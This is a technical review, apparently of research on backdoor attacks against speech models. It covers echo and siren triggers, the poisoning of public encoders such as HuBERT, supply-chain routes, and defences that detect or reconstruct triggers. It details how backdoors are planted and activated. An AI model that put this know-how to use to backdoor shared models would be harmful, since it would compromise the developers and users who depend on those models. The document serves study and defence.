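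The background noise did much better, so triggers learned from files don't always fail in a room. It represents TrojanNN's trigger, which Liu and colleagues never tested over the air. But Chen and colleagues don't say whether they computed the noise from the network, as TrojanNN does, so their result is better evidence for noise triggers in general than for TrojanNN. They attribute the lower accuracy on clean speech to placing the noise at the beginning, which disrupts models that rely on context.

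The comparison favours TrojanRoom in two ways. First, its training clips contained an imitation of the test room's echo, while those with tones or noise apparently did not. Simulated echo in training roughly doubled the success of Zhang and colleagues' data-poisoning attack on replayed speech. A fairer test would have added the same artificial echoes to the clips with the tone. Second, TrojanRoom's success rate counts only the source class, which has no correct label among the words or speakers the model is supposed to recognise, whereas the earlier triggers were designed to override any word.

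A later experiment by some of the same researchers gave a different result for tones. In a meeting room, Wang and colleagues played clips containing a plain tone, an environmental sound or TrojanRoom's echo, and recorded them on three phones. For speaker recognition, all three triggers worked every time. For spoken-word recognition, the environmental sound worked every time, the tone 90% of the time and the echo 93.3% of the time, a difference between the last two of one recording out of 30 per trigger.

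Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and inserted the triggers before the usual augmentation. If the augmentation included echoes, they trained their network on reverberant versions of the tone. So the tone may have done poorly in the earlier comparison more because of how Chen and colleagues trained the network than because of any weakness of tones.

### Why one attack scored both 99% and 35%

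The optimised perturbation comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers*, who report an average success rate above 99% both in files and over the air. The attacker plays a short sound while someone else is talking. The researchers train the sound and the network together, inserting the sound at random positions and simulating the distortions of playback. They also make the sound resemble an environmental one, such as birdsong. In Chen and colleagues' reproduction, the attack succeeded between 35% and 98% of the time, depending on the model.

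The upper end of that range is close to Shi and colleagues' average, so part of the gap may come from the choice of models. Control over training probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues also adjusted the perturbation while the network trained.

The sounds themselves probably differed. Chen and colleagues mention the random positions but not the imitation of environmental sounds. Their perturbation had obvious high-frequency artefacts, and on short commands it changed the MFCCs far more than the tones or the noise did. Loudspeakers, microphones and room surfaces usually weaken high frequencies more than low ones, so a perturbation that depends on high frequencies loses more when it is played and recorded.

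Loudness may have mattered too. Chen and colleagues limited the perturbation to 2% of the maximum amplitude and appear to have played it in the same recording as the speech, which fixes its volume relative to the speech. An attacker who plays the trigger separately can make it louder. The rooms were also quite reverberant, since a furnished living room typically has a reverberation time of about half a second. The simulated distortions in the reproduction would have helped less if they covered only shorter echoes.

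Each team also had more reason to tune its own attack than a competitor's. Playing Shi and colleagues' original sound to their original network in the same five rooms would show how much of the gap comes from the reproduction.

A third group's results suggest that a 99% success rate over the air is unusually high. In *FlowMur*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimised a trigger on a substitute network, without access to the victim's. They added background noise in training but no simulated echo. The attack succeeded 99.83% of the time with files, 82.67% with recordings played from 1 metre away in a quiet laboratory, and 63.56% in a restaurant. When six people spoke live in the laboratory, it succeeded more than 79% of the time for each.

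Lan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than Shi and colleagues do, so some loss was likely. Loudness can also complicate such comparisons. In the files, the trigger was 30 decibels quieter than the speech, but in their live test it played by default at 55 decibels, as loud as the speech. The live success rate therefore doesn't show that the quiet trigger, which most listeners failed to notice in the files, would work in a room.

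Six researchers worked on both Shi and colleagues' attack and the striped trigger, for which Zhang and colleagues report 81.0% in physical attacks. The striped trigger was meant to be inaudible, which is harder, whereas Lan and colleagues describe Shi and colleagues' trigger as audible. The 99% may be accurate for an audible sound trained together with the network, but it is a poor estimate for optimised triggers in general.

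### A person speaking in the room

Most of TrojanRoom's results come from tests that used a loudspeaker in place of a human attacker. Chen and colleagues also asked five people to speak 1.5 metres from the microphone, each saying 200 short commands and 50 longer utterances. The attack's average success rate ranged from 43% to 95% for word recognition and from 86% to 100% for speaker recognition. The word-recognition backdoor was much less reliable for some combinations of person and model than in the loudspeaker tests.

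The number of echoes may explain part of the difference. As Gaubitch and Looney, in *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection*, point out, live speech passes through one room, while a replayed recording can carry the echoes of two. With s for the voice itself and h₀ for the echo in the original recording, the three cases are:

- poisoned training clip: h ∗ h₀ ∗ s
- recording played in the room: h ∗ h₀ ∗ s + n
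- live speech: h ∗ s + n

The loudspeaker test thus matches the training data more closely than a live attack does. This difference may be small if the original speakers were close to their microphones. The volunteers' voices were also new to the networks, which could have lowered the attack's success rate on words.

Because the volunteers were not in the training data, the speaker backdoor can't depend on one attacker's voice. This makes the attack more flexible, but the model might also identify an innocent visitor as the target person. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this would happen.

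The attacker's position also matters. Chen and colleagues moved the loudspeaker to 41 places in one room of 6.8 by 5.85 metres. Against word recognition, the attack's success rate was above 80% at all but one of them. It fell to 63.4% at the remaining place, apparently right beside the microphone, where the echo is weakest relative to the direct sound. Against speaker recognition, the lowest success rate was 86.1%. The attack still worked from more than 5 metres away, where an added sound would usually be fainter.

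The room also has to stay much as it was when the attacker estimated its echo. Adding or removing chairs made little difference, and neither did up to ten people walking around. Moving the desks and chairs or rearranging the whole room greatly reduced the success rate.

Even when it works, the backdoor in word recognition does little more than let the attacker say a harmless-sounding word in place of the command. The one in speaker recognition is more useful because it lets a stranger pass as someone else. Software that detects replayed recordings offers little protection, since the attacker doesn't use a loudspeaker. Two such detectors had error rates of 42% and 39% in separating triggered live speech from ordinary live speech, not far from the 50% error rate of guessing.

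Defenders can use the echo's sensitivity to change to detect the trigger. Wang and colleagues alter each incoming recording in several ways, including adding noise or another room's echo, and check whether the model's answer changes. They also mix the recording with other speech to find triggers that are unusually hard to override. For TrojanRoom, their detector gave a triggered clip a higher suspicion score than a clean one in 95.7% of comparisons. Most of this performance came from altering the recordings, and mixing alone achieved only 58.1%.

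## FAB: a siren that disables a speech model's embeddings

TrojanRoom works only in a room whose echo the attacker has prepared for. Yun and colleagues designed FAB (Foundation Acoustic model Backdoor) to work wherever the attacker can play an everyday sound, such as a siren or a dog's bark. The attacker plants the backdoor in a public speech encoder, such as HuBERT, before other developers build on it. When a siren sounds near the microphone of a product that uses the encoder, the encoder outputs nearly the same vector regardless of what anyone is saying, so the models that depend on it fail.

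### A sound as the trigger, a vector as the effect

FAB is easy to mistake for an attack with a feature-space trigger, because the attacker picks a vector in the embedding. A feature-space trigger would replace the encoder's output g(x) with an edited version T(g(x)). With FAB, the attacker only adds a sound δ to the speech x. Training has changed the encoder from g to ĝ, so that

ĝ(x + δ) ≈ v for practically every x

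where v is a fixed vector. In the main experiments every entry of v is 1, but random vectors worked nearly as well. Probably no sound makes an ordinary encoder produce such a vector, but here training fits the encoder to the sound. Whether the trigger can be physically produced depends only on the siren, which any loudspeaker can play.

Yun and colleagues define their attack's damage in terms of the embedding. Huang and colleagues instead use the embedding to design their timbre trigger, and their backdoor causes an ordinary wrong label. One of their timbre triggers produced that label for 97.5% to 99.1% of clips, depending on the network.

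The idea of a fixed output vector comes from *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which describes an attack on language models such as BERT. Whenever a text contains the trigger word, the backdoored model passes the same vector to any classifier built on it. In the paper's example, the title "Don Quixote" makes a classifier label a glowing book review as negative. The researchers also uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, a public model library, which confirmed the threat.

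Yun and colleagues adapted this method to HuBERT and compared it with FAB on transcription. With the siren present, the older method raised the word error rate to 59.4% and FAB to 98.4%. On ordinary speech, the older method raised the rate from 11.4% to 14.2%, while FAB left it unchanged.

### Five requirements and a two-part loss

Yun and colleagues set five requirements for the trigger:

| Requirement | Meaning | How they try to meet it |
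| --- | --- | --- |
| Physically realizable | Ordinary equipment can play and record the sound | No special step in training; a test in a room |
| Input-agnostic | It works whatever the victim says | Training mixes the sound with many different recordings |
| Free of synchronisation | It works at any point in the recording | Training inserts the sound at random points |
| Inconspicuous | Nobody would find the sound strange | They choose a common sound: a siren, bark, flute or oboe |
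| Non-destructive | It barely harms a model without the backdoor | They limit its length and volume, then test it on a clean encoder |

The last requirement distinguishes a backdoor from jamming. Loud enough noise can ruin a transcript, so a backdoor gives an attacker a new ability only if the sound would be harmless without it.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = κ · D(ĝ(x + δ), v) + L(x)

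The first part measures how far the encoder's output points away from v when the speech contains the siren. The second part measures how badly the encoder does its original task on clean speech, and κ sets the balance between the two. Without the second part, training could produce an encoder that outputs v for every input, which nobody would use.

For HuBERT, that task is predicting clusters of similar sounds. Developers often don't publish the clusters, so the attacker makes new ones by grouping the public encoder's outputs. An attacker with the original clusters and training data did only slightly better, so keeping them private offers little protection. The attack also used about 115 hours of unlabelled speech from another collection. With a quarter of that speech, the siren raised the word error rate only to 25.4%.

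The layer on which training imposes the vector v affects which tasks the siren disrupts, because many systems use a weighted mixture of all the encoder's layers, not just the last one. When Yun and colleagues imposed v on the last layer, the siren still ruined transcription, which uses that layer. But speaker identification remained 74.3% accurate, presumably because its classifier could rely on earlier layers. They therefore imposed v on an intermediate layer, so that the siren would also disrupt every later layer.

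### Nine tasks with and without the siren

Yun and colleagues tested the encoder on nine tasks, eight of them from SUPERB, a benchmark for speech encoders. They mixed the siren into audio files 10 decibels quieter than the speech. The first four rows of the table give error rates, where lower is better, and the next four give accuracy. Translation quality is a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

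| Task | Clean encoder, speech | Clean encoder, speech and siren | Backdoored encoder, speech | Backdoored encoder, speech and siren |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcription (words) | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Phoneme recognition | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Speaker verification | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Finding who spoke when | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |
| Keyword spotting | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
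| Intent classification | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Emotion recognition | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Speaker identification | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| English-to-German translation | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

The clean encoder with the siren is the control that several earlier experiments lack. The siren worsened its results by at most 3 points on any task, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of the collapse in the last column. Another encoder, WavLM, gave similar results.

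The backdoor is better hidden in some tasks than in others. Speaker identification lost 5 points on ordinary speech, and almost 12 with a bark as the trigger. A developer who compared the encoder's scores with published ones might notice the drop.

The damage to speaker verification is also harder to interpret than the damage to transcription. The verification error rate is measured at the setting where the system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a stranger, so the rise to 31.3% doesn't show whether a siren at the door would lock people out or let strangers in. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and the other three sounds raised the rate only to between 15.6% and 19.1%.

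An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%, so rates just below that could mean the recogniser outputs almost nothing. A user would notice that sooner than a plausible but wrong sentence. Yun and colleagues don't report what the failed transcripts contained.

The siren apparently does damage even in parts of the recording where it isn't playing. Fortier and colleagues couldn't replace a transcript with a single typewriter click, but FAB ruins nearly every word with one siren that covers only part of the recording. Training may explain the difference. Fortier and colleagues trained their system to output a target sentence, while Yun and colleagues trained the encoder's vectors directly, and transformer layers can carry a sound's effect to other parts of the recording.

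The attack also depends on how loud the siren was in training. An encoder trained only with the siren 10 decibels below the speech had an error rate of 53.7% when the siren was 20 decibels below it. When training also included the quieter siren, the rate was 93.4%. An attacker who wants to use a faint trigger therefore has to train the encoder with one before publishing it.

### The room test

For the room test, Yun and colleagues played 204 recordings on an iPad one metre from a laptop's microphone and transcribed the result. In one version, one loudspeaker played both the speech and the siren. In the other, a second loudspeaker played the siren from a metre away on the opposite side, which more closely resembles an attacker adding a sound while someone else talks.

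| Input | Word error rate, clean model | Word error rate, backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech from files | 11.22% | 11.46% |
| Speech played in the room | 15.30% | 16.56% |
| Speech and siren from files | 13.77% | 99.88% |
| Speech and siren from one loudspeaker | 25.11% | 80.71% |
| Speech and siren from two loudspeakers | 24.84% | 82.74% |

The clean model's errors make it possible to split the backdoored model's error rate into parts. With two loudspeakers:

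- ordinary transcription errors: 11.22 points
- playback in the room: 15.30 − 11.22 = 4.08 points
- the siren's effect on a clean model: 24.84 − 15.30 = 9.54 points
- the backdoored model in place of the clean one: 82.74 − 24.84 = 57.90 points

With one loudspeaker, the last part is 55.60 points. In both versions, the backdoored model made slightly more errors than the clean one even without the siren, a difference of 1.26 points. Subtracting this leaves about 54 points for the backdoor's response to the siren with one loudspeaker and 57 with two. The same calculation for files gives about 86 points.

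The backdoor therefore caused roughly two thirds of the errors in the room, and it lost about a third of its effect when the audio was played aloud and recorded instead of read from a file. That is still a large effect for an encoder that was not deliberately trained for playback. The data-poisoning version of Zhang and colleagues' striped trigger, also trained without echo, failed in more than half of replays. The siren may have survived playback better because it was much louder.

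The siren in the room seems to have been louder than the one that passed the non-destructive test. Yun and colleagues matched the perceived loudness of siren and speech for playback, but in the main file experiments the siren was 10 decibels weaker than the speech. The extra volume could explain why the clean model lost almost 10 points in the room but less than 3 in files, and it may also have made the backdoor easier to activate. A room test with the siren 10 decibels below the speech would show how much of the 57 points depends on the volume.

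The siren was also loud, measuring about 80 decibels at the microphone against a background of about 60. People may ignore a passing siren at that volume, but only because the sound is familiar. An attacker playing it indoors from a visible loudspeaker would be easier to catch.

Moving the siren to its own loudspeaker barely changed the result, so the backdoor doesn't depend on the speech and the siren sharing the same echo. But the speech was recorded, and the test covered only transcription, in one room and at one distance. It doesn't show whether a siren played in a room would disable speaker verification, where the effect was already much weaker in tests on audio files.

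These error rates also aren't attack success rates. An average of 82.74% could mean that the model got every word wrong in most recordings and none wrong in a few, or that it got about four fifths of the words wrong in every recording. An attacker who wants to block one particular command would need to know which of these happened.

### A beep, then a bark

An everyday sound used as a trigger could activate the backdoor by accident. If any passing ambulance disabled a voice assistant, its owner would soon look for the cause. Yun and colleagues don't report whether other recordings of sirens or barks activate the backdoor, so the size of this risk is unknown.

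Their answer is a trigger made of two sounds in a fixed order, a beep followed by a bark. They tested it on transcription with audio files:

| Sound added to the speech | Word error rate, clean model | Word error rate, backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Bark | 18.6% | 14.9% |
| Beep | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Bark, then beep | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Beep, then bark | 14.2% | 81.9% |

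The backdoor responded only when both sounds played in the right order. With either sound alone, or both in the wrong order, the backdoored model made slightly fewer errors than the clean one. Its training may have included these incomplete or misordered triggers as harmless background noise, though Yun and colleagues don't describe such a step.

The extra selectivity makes the trigger somewhat weaker than a bark alone, which produced 96.0% errors in the main experiments. Yun and colleagues report no room test of the two-part trigger. An echo wouldn't change the order of the sounds, but it could blur the end of the beep into the start of the bark. They also don't report how precisely the attacker has to time the gap, or whether another dog's bark would work. A microwave and a dog in the same kitchen could still produce the sequence by chance, but much less often than the dog barks.

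### No control over the output

FAB can stop a system from working, but it isn't designed to make the system write a chosen sentence or accept a chosen person. Yun and colleagues give up that control because their attacker doesn't know which task or labels the encoder will be used for. Shen and colleagues suggest a partial solution for text, in which the attacker plants several triggers, each with its own vector, and later tries them on the finished product to see which label each one gives. This might also work for an audio classifier with few labels, but the FAB experiments don't test it.

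Attackers who know more about the task can control the output. *Hidden in Plain Sound* describes an attack that trains Whisper to transcribe everyday noises as whole phrases, such as an order to a robotic vehicle. The attacker has to poison the recordings the victim uses to adapt Whisper to the task. A voice activity detector can often cut out the noise because the attack attaches it to the speech without overlapping the words. A siren that overlaps the words would be harder to remove this way.

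In *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023) control a model without knowing its task, but their trigger is much harder to use in a room. They alter the weights of layers that shorten the signal by skipping positions, so that small changes to particular audio samples have an outsized effect. The attacker can then adjust one recording until its internal representation resembles that of another. This worked more than 93% of the time on wav2vec 2.0. But the attacker must calculate a new change for every recording and place it on exact samples, so the trigger can be produced by editing the recording but not by adding a sound in the room.

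### Removing the backdoor

Training later parts of a system on clean speech is not enough to remove FAB. It did remove the transcription backdoor of Fortier and colleagues, apparently because their encoder's output still contained much of the original speech. FAB's encoder outputs nearly the same vector for every utterance, so later components can recover little of the speech. For the eight SUPERB tasks, developers normally train only a small model on top of a fixed encoder, so it is unsurprising that the backdoor survives there.

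Two defences that need less training didn't solve the problem for transcription. Removing 60% of the neurons, starting with those least useful for ordinary speech, reduced the error rate with the siren from 98.4% to 37.3%, but roughly doubled the error rate on ordinary speech, to 23.4%. Deleting some of the input frames never brought the error rate with the siren below 98%, and deleting 40% of them raised the error rate on ordinary speech to 83.2%.

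Retraining the whole system worked much better. Yun and colleagues normally adapted the encoder to transcription with 10 hours of labelled speech. When they used at least 80 hours and trained for almost 13 times as long, the error rate with the siren fell below 20%, close to the clean model's 14.4%. An attacker who used twice as much speech to plant the backdoor regained some of the effect, but only against developers with 60 hours of labelled speech or less.

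Yun and colleagues consider this defence too demanding for general use, because people download encoders to avoid such training. It is fairly easy to apply to English transcription, because LibriSpeech, the collection they used, offers far more than 80 hours of labelled speech for free. Developers working on emotion recognition, or on a language with few recordings, may have no comparable collection.

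## What feature-space results show about the threat

Yun and colleagues could measure how much of their backdoor's effect survived in a room, because the siren was a sound from the start. A trigger written into a spectrogram or an embedding allows no such comparison until someone turns it into audio. Its attack success rate may be higher than any real sound could achieve. The difference is the inflation:

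inflation = success rate with edited features − success rate with the closest sound the attacker can make

None of the backdoor studies described so far measured both terms for the same trigger and model. Tang and colleagues never converted TrojanNet's spectrogram pattern to audio. Zhang, Phan and colleagues turned their stripes into sound before measuring any success rate. Koerich and colleagues converted edited music spectrograms to audio, but their networks had no backdoor. The inflation can therefore only be estimated from these studies.

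### Two ways to count the loss

TrojanWave gives the best basis for estimating how much an attack's success rate would fall after conversion to sound, because Hanif and colleagues tested the noise and the spectrogram edit separately. If the conversion completely destroyed the edit, leaving only the noise, the average success rate would fall by about 54 percentage points.

But an attacker who could only use sound wouldn't train a model to expect a feature-space edit. They could use a trigger like FlowMur's, which is a sound throughout and did only about 5 points worse in the same setup. The published results could therefore greatly overstate how well the feature-space trigger works while only slightly overstating the threat. Both estimates come from one paper's tests on audio files, and the estimate for the threat would change if someone developed a better sound trigger.

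A sound can also lose some of its effect on the way to the microphone. This second loss varies too much for a single correction factor to predict a trigger's score in a room from its score on features. It ranged from none, for the environmental sound that Wang and colleagues replayed, to more than half, for the data-poisoning version of the striped trigger when training included no echo.

Converting the edited features to sound and back, then testing the same model again, would measure the inflation directly, with fairly little effort and no loudspeaker. Retraining the model on the rebuilt audio would then show how much of the loss an attacker could recover.

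### Codes, timing and audibility

TrojanNet's attack looks very flexible because each of its 4,368 codes can stand for a different label. Sound could in principle carry that many messages, since choosing one code takes about 12 bits and old telephone modems sent thousands of bits per second as sound.

The codes are too similar, though. Many pairs differ in only two of the sixteen pixels, so a single wrong pixel can make it impossible to tell which code the attacker meant. To remain distinguishable after one wrong pixel, two codes can share at most three of their five dark pixels. Every code contains five groups of four dark pixels, and no two codes may then have such a group in common. Sixteen pixels form only 1,820 groups of four, which leaves at most

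1,820 / 5 = 364 codes

A played sound would probably reproduce more than one pixel incorrectly, which would lower the number further. The number is calculated from the patterns rather than measured, so it is only an upper bound.

Experiments with audio files have used far fewer triggers at once. Huang and colleagues planted five voice timbres together as triggers in each of four keyword recognisers. The triggers succeeded 96.7% to 97.5% of the time with ordinary training on several timbres, and 98.9% to 99.7% with the full training method.

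Exact timing can inflate a result in a similar way, since TrojanNet's code and TrojanWave's table of factors both have a fixed place in the spectrogram. Zhang, Mi and colleagues measured the effect of bad timing most clearly. When they shifted the change they had made to the speech, it caused few more errors than random noise. This is good evidence about changes computed to fit one recording, but weaker evidence about backdoors, because an attacker can train a model on triggers at random positions, as Yun and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues put their borrowed timbre at the beginning, middle or end of the speech and found no significant difference in success. The need for exact alignment is therefore a weakness of particular designs, including some waveform triggers.

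Claims about stealth are harder to check when they rest on distances between features. Hanif and colleagues report an average spectral distance of 0.12 decibels between clean and triggered clips. A five-second recording has about 500 frames. If a trigger changed five of them by 12 decibels each and left the others alone, the average would be

5 × 12 / 500 = 0.12 decibels

A burst like that could well be audible as a click. The average therefore can't rule out that TrojanWave's trigger is audible, though the example doesn't show that it is.

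The same problem affects adversarial attacks, which need no backdoor. *SoundBreak*, a study of audio attacks on models that also process video and text, counts distortion as low if LPIPS, a measure designed for comparing images, is at most 0.08 and the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 0 decibels. At 0 decibels the added sound has as much energy as the original, and most people would notice it.

Lan and colleagues measured listeners' suspicion directly, which a spectral distance cannot do. In their listening study, 68% of participants considered the poisoned clips clean, compared with 78.4% for unaltered clips. The trigger made listeners somewhat more suspicious, but more than a fifth were suspicious of ordinary recordings too.

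### What two defence papers tested

Results from testing defences may not apply to real attacks if the triggers cannot be played as sound. *MDTD* initially appears to have this problem because the network it tests takes mel spectrograms as input. It reports attack success rates of 99.95% and 99.93% for two audio triggers on that network.

The defence estimates how much noise it takes to change the network's answer. Triggered inputs usually need more noise than clean ones, so it flags inputs whose answers are unusually hard to change. For the audio test, the researchers trained a recurrent network on ten words from Speech Commands.

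The paper defines both triggers on a one-dimensional array x, in which a fixed noise pattern replaces or joins a stretch of w values:

x_T[i : i+w] = (1 − α) · x[i : i+w] + α · noise

The Modified trigger uses α = 1, and the Blend trigger uses an α between 0.05 and 0.2. One sentence in the paper describes an audio input as "a set of frequencies", but the equation refers to a time interval in a one-dimensional recording, which fits a waveform rather than a mel spectrogram. If the published code follows the equation, the network computed its spectrograms from audio that already contained the noise, so neither success rate was inflated by inserting the trigger in feature space.

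The triggers still differ in how easily an attacker could produce them. Blend weakens the speech by at most 2 decibels, so a loudspeaker playing the noise over someone's voice would produce nearly the same effect. Modified deletes the speech where the noise is added. That is easy in a file, but in a room the noise would have to drown out the speech or fall in a pause. The paper reports no test with a loudspeaker.

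The detector itself did only moderately well. The researchers set its threshold to allow false alarms on 15% of clean clips, but it flagged 20.4% to 22.4% of new ones. They combine detections and false alarms into one score:

F₁ = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

TPR is the share of triggered clips that the detector catches, and TNR is the share of clean clips that it lets through. A score of 0.81 with 20.4% false alarms means it caught about 82% of the triggered clips. At that false alarm rate, a voice assistant would reject about a fifth of ordinary commands, which would make it close to unusable.

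There is less doubt about the seven attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, because all their models take raw waveforms as input and they inserted the triggers before the training software processed the audio. The attacks succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time. The detector, STEP, ranked a triggered clip as more suspicious than a clean one in 97.92% of comparisons on average.

Wang and colleagues call one of the seven triggers ultrasonic, but both their datasets have 16,000 samples per second, which is too few to represent ultrasound. They may have raised the sampling rate first, as Koffas and colleagues did. If they instead wrote a 21 kHz tone straight into the existing samples, the result would be an audible 5 kHz tone. They don't say which they did, so the detector's perfect score on this trigger is hard to interpret.

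In the meeting-room test by Wang and colleagues, the success rates imply that the backdoor fired for 175 of the 180 recordings, and the detector flagged all 175. However, they report no false-alarm rate for clean speech played and recorded in the same way. If the loudspeaker and room make any recording look unusual, the detector might flag much clean speech too.

Neither paper supports the complaint that defences are tested on triggers that cannot be played as sound. TrojanWave supports that complaint better, because it reports its defence's results for the full trigger, half of which exists only in the spectrogram. The defence could work better or worse against a playable trigger.

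Results for one kind of trigger can be a poor guide to another, even when both are real sounds. Wang and colleagues also tested STRIP, an older defence that mixes a recording with other clips and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. It ranked the clips correctly in 99.97% of comparisons for a plain tone, but in only about 76% for TrojanRoom's echo and for emotional speech. A tone remains after mixing, but dry speech from another clip can hide an echo. A pattern pasted onto a spectrogram might behave more like the tone, in which case a defence that caught it could still miss the echo.

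Preprocessing can also determine whether a defense works. SCALE-UP, which changes a clip's volume and checks whether the model's output changes, did no better than chance in the main experiments because the software rescaled every clip to a standard volume. On a speaker-verification system without that step, it was right in more than 98% of comparisons.

Second-hand descriptions can make a trigger seem easier or harder to produce as sound than it is. Huang and colleagues describe a group of attacks as converting speech into spectrograms and then adding disturbances. The group includes Koffas and colleagues' tone and Shi and colleagues' noise, but both teams mixed their triggers into the audio. Another attack in the group uses what its designers call a one-hot spectrum, a name that suggests a single bright pixel. Wang and colleagues point out that the pattern is equivalent to a steady sine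 tone. That is true if the spectrum covers the whole clip, but no sound would match one bright entry in a single short frame with silence around it. To classify a trigger, a reader has to find the equation or line of code that applies it.

### Triggers that a defence reconstructs

Some defences try to recover an unknown trigger from a suspect model. Neural Cleanse, which *MDTD* cites as a leading example for images, looks for a small change that makes the model give the same label to every input. For a spectrogram model, the search would adjust a mask m and a pattern p to minimise

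Σ loss(f((1 − m) ⊙ C + m ⊙ p), y) + λ · size(m)

Here C is a clean spectrogram, f is the model and y is the suspected label. The mask marks which entries to replace, and λ sets the penalty for replacing many. If one label needs a far smaller mask than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

This search does not require the edited table to correspond to any sound. It can return a few isolated pixels or one loud frame between silent ones, patterns that no waveform produces. The result may therefore be useless to someone who wants to know which sound to listen for.

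A search in feature space can also raise a false alarm. *MDTD* describes "natural backdoors", which are fixed changes to an input that steer a model to a chosen label even though nobody planted a backdoor. A spectrogram model might have natural backdoors that no sound can activate, and the search could mistake one for an attack.

Searching for a sound d instead avoids unplayable results:

Σ loss(f(F(x + d)), y) + λ · ‖d‖

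The search now includes the feature map F, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, so every candidate is a waveform. But it covers only sounds added to the speech, so it would probably miss an echo or a change of pitch.

A reconstructed trigger can expose a backdoor even if it can't be played as sound. *TIJO* (2023) describes a defence against backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures, including backdoors that need one trigger in the picture and another in the question. The defence reconstructs the visual trigger in the features of detected objects instead of in the pixels. On these two-part backdoors, it raised the detection AUC from 0.6 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The defence only had to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, so it didn't matter whether a picture with those features existed. The paper doesn't test whether this carries over to audio.

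### What researchers call physical

Lan and colleagues divide audio triggers into two groups, which roughly correspond to editing a recording and adding a sound to it. Audio-specific triggers, such as a raised pitch or a converted voice, require the attacker to have the recording in advance. Audio-agnostic triggers use the same sound for every recording, so an attacker could play them while someone is talking.

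Their comparison table covers four earlier attacks from the second group and lists all four as at least partly usable in physical settings: the 21 kHz tone, natural sounds such as birdsong, Shi and colleagues' optimised noise, and an attack that picks an ambient sound likely to occur near the victim. The last needs no loudspeaker, but the attacker may have to wait a long time for the sound. According to the table, only Shi and colleagues' attack and FlowMur have triggers that work at any position in the recording.

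Yun and colleagues count the 21 kHz tone among the attacks that are not physically realizable, because the trigger has to be synchronised with the speech. The two papers agree that Koffas and colleagues used fixed positions, but disagree about whether this disqualifies the attack.

Filtering is arguably a bigger problem for the tone than synchronisation. An attacker who trained the model with a tone covering the whole clip could leave it playing, but Lan and colleagues object that speech recognition systems commonly use low-pass filters that remove ultrasound. Neither classification reflects the result of the phone test, where the backdoor fired reliably only when nobody was speaking.

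Wang and colleagues call the sine tone, the environmental sound and TrojanRoom "physically realizable". Yun and colleagues use the term for attacks in which the attacker produces a trigger that the microphone records along with the victim's speech. TrojanRoom doesn't fit that description well, because the attacker speaks instead of the victim and adds no sound. When a comparison table marks an attack as "physical", it helps to check who was speaking in the test and how often the backdoor activated.

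### Attackers who can write features directly

The case against feature-space triggers assumes that the attacker has to use a microphone or an audio file, but some systems can be attacked by another route.

Google released AudioSet, a collection of labels for about two million ten-second clips from YouTube, with features in place of the audio. For each second, a neural network computed a vector of 128 numbers, each rounded to one byte. Someone who hosts or repackages the download could add a trigger to some of these vectors and change their labels. Any classifier trained on that copy might then contain a backdoor.

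Once the classifier is in use, its owner computes the vectors from new audio, so the attacker needs a sound that produces the triggered vectors. This should be easier than for HuBERT because each vector summarises just under a second of audio, or about 15,000 samples, so many small edits to a vector probably correspond to some sound. The vectors are also rounded, so the sound can produce them with small errors. Google has published a compatible network that an attacker could use to search for the sound. Finding one fixed sound that produces the trigger when mixed with any recording would be harder, if it is possible at all.

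Phone-to-server systems can expose features while the model is in use. In 2000, the European standards body ETSI published a standard for distributed speech recognition in which the phone computes MFCCs and sends them instead of audio. For every 10 milliseconds, the phone sends 13 coefficients and an energy value, compressed to 44 bits. Anyone who writes their own client can send any values the format allows, without making a sound. The compression replaces pairs of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed table, so a trigger has to survive that rounding, but it doesn't have to match a waveform.

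This attacker controls only their own requests, like someone who uploads an edited audio file. To change another user's features, they would have to compromise that person's phone or connection. Most voice services today appear to send compressed audio instead of MFCCs, so few users are likely to be exposed this way.

In federated training, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the weight changes to a server, which combines them. Each participant controls the features, labels and training code on their own device, and the data never reaches the server. An attacker could therefore train on edited spectrograms and pass the backdoor to the shared model through the weight changes. Wang and colleagues' review includes an attack on federated speaker verification. But other users' devices compute features from their own microphones, so a trigger must still reach those devices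 as sound.

The model supply chain gives an attacker the most control. A developer may download a speech system's encoder, connector and language model from different publishers, along with the code that prepares the audio. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish a backdoored model with trigger code and can also break into a speech service. The same access would let the attacker edit features.

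| Route | What the attacker can write in training | What the attacker can write in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precomputed embeddings | Stored features and labels, if the attacker distributes them | Nothing; the trigger has to be a sound |
| MFCCs sent by phone | Nothing, unless the operator trains on what users send | Features in the attacker's own requests |
| Federated training | Features, labels and weight changes from the attacker's device | Features on the attacker's own device |
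| Tampered model package | The weights, and possibly the code that computes features | Features on every machine that runs the altered code |

Only the tampered package lets an attacker write features in both stages and apply them to someone else's speech. The usual objection is that an attacker whose code runs inside the victim's system could change the model's output directly, without a backdoor.

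That objection is strong, but it leaves out concealment. A programmer reading the code would probably notice an instruction to return a wrong answer. A slight adjustment to a spectrogram looks like ordinary audio processing, and the harmful rule stays hidden in the weights. An attacker who expects an inspection might therefore prefer a feature-space backdoor, though none of the papers above documents a real case.

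### When a feature-space test gives an upper bound

Defenders can get something useful from triggers that nobody could play. Let R be the set of features that the attacker can produce with sound, and let A be the set of features that a test allows. If A contains everything in R, then for the same model

best success rate in A ≥ best success rate in R

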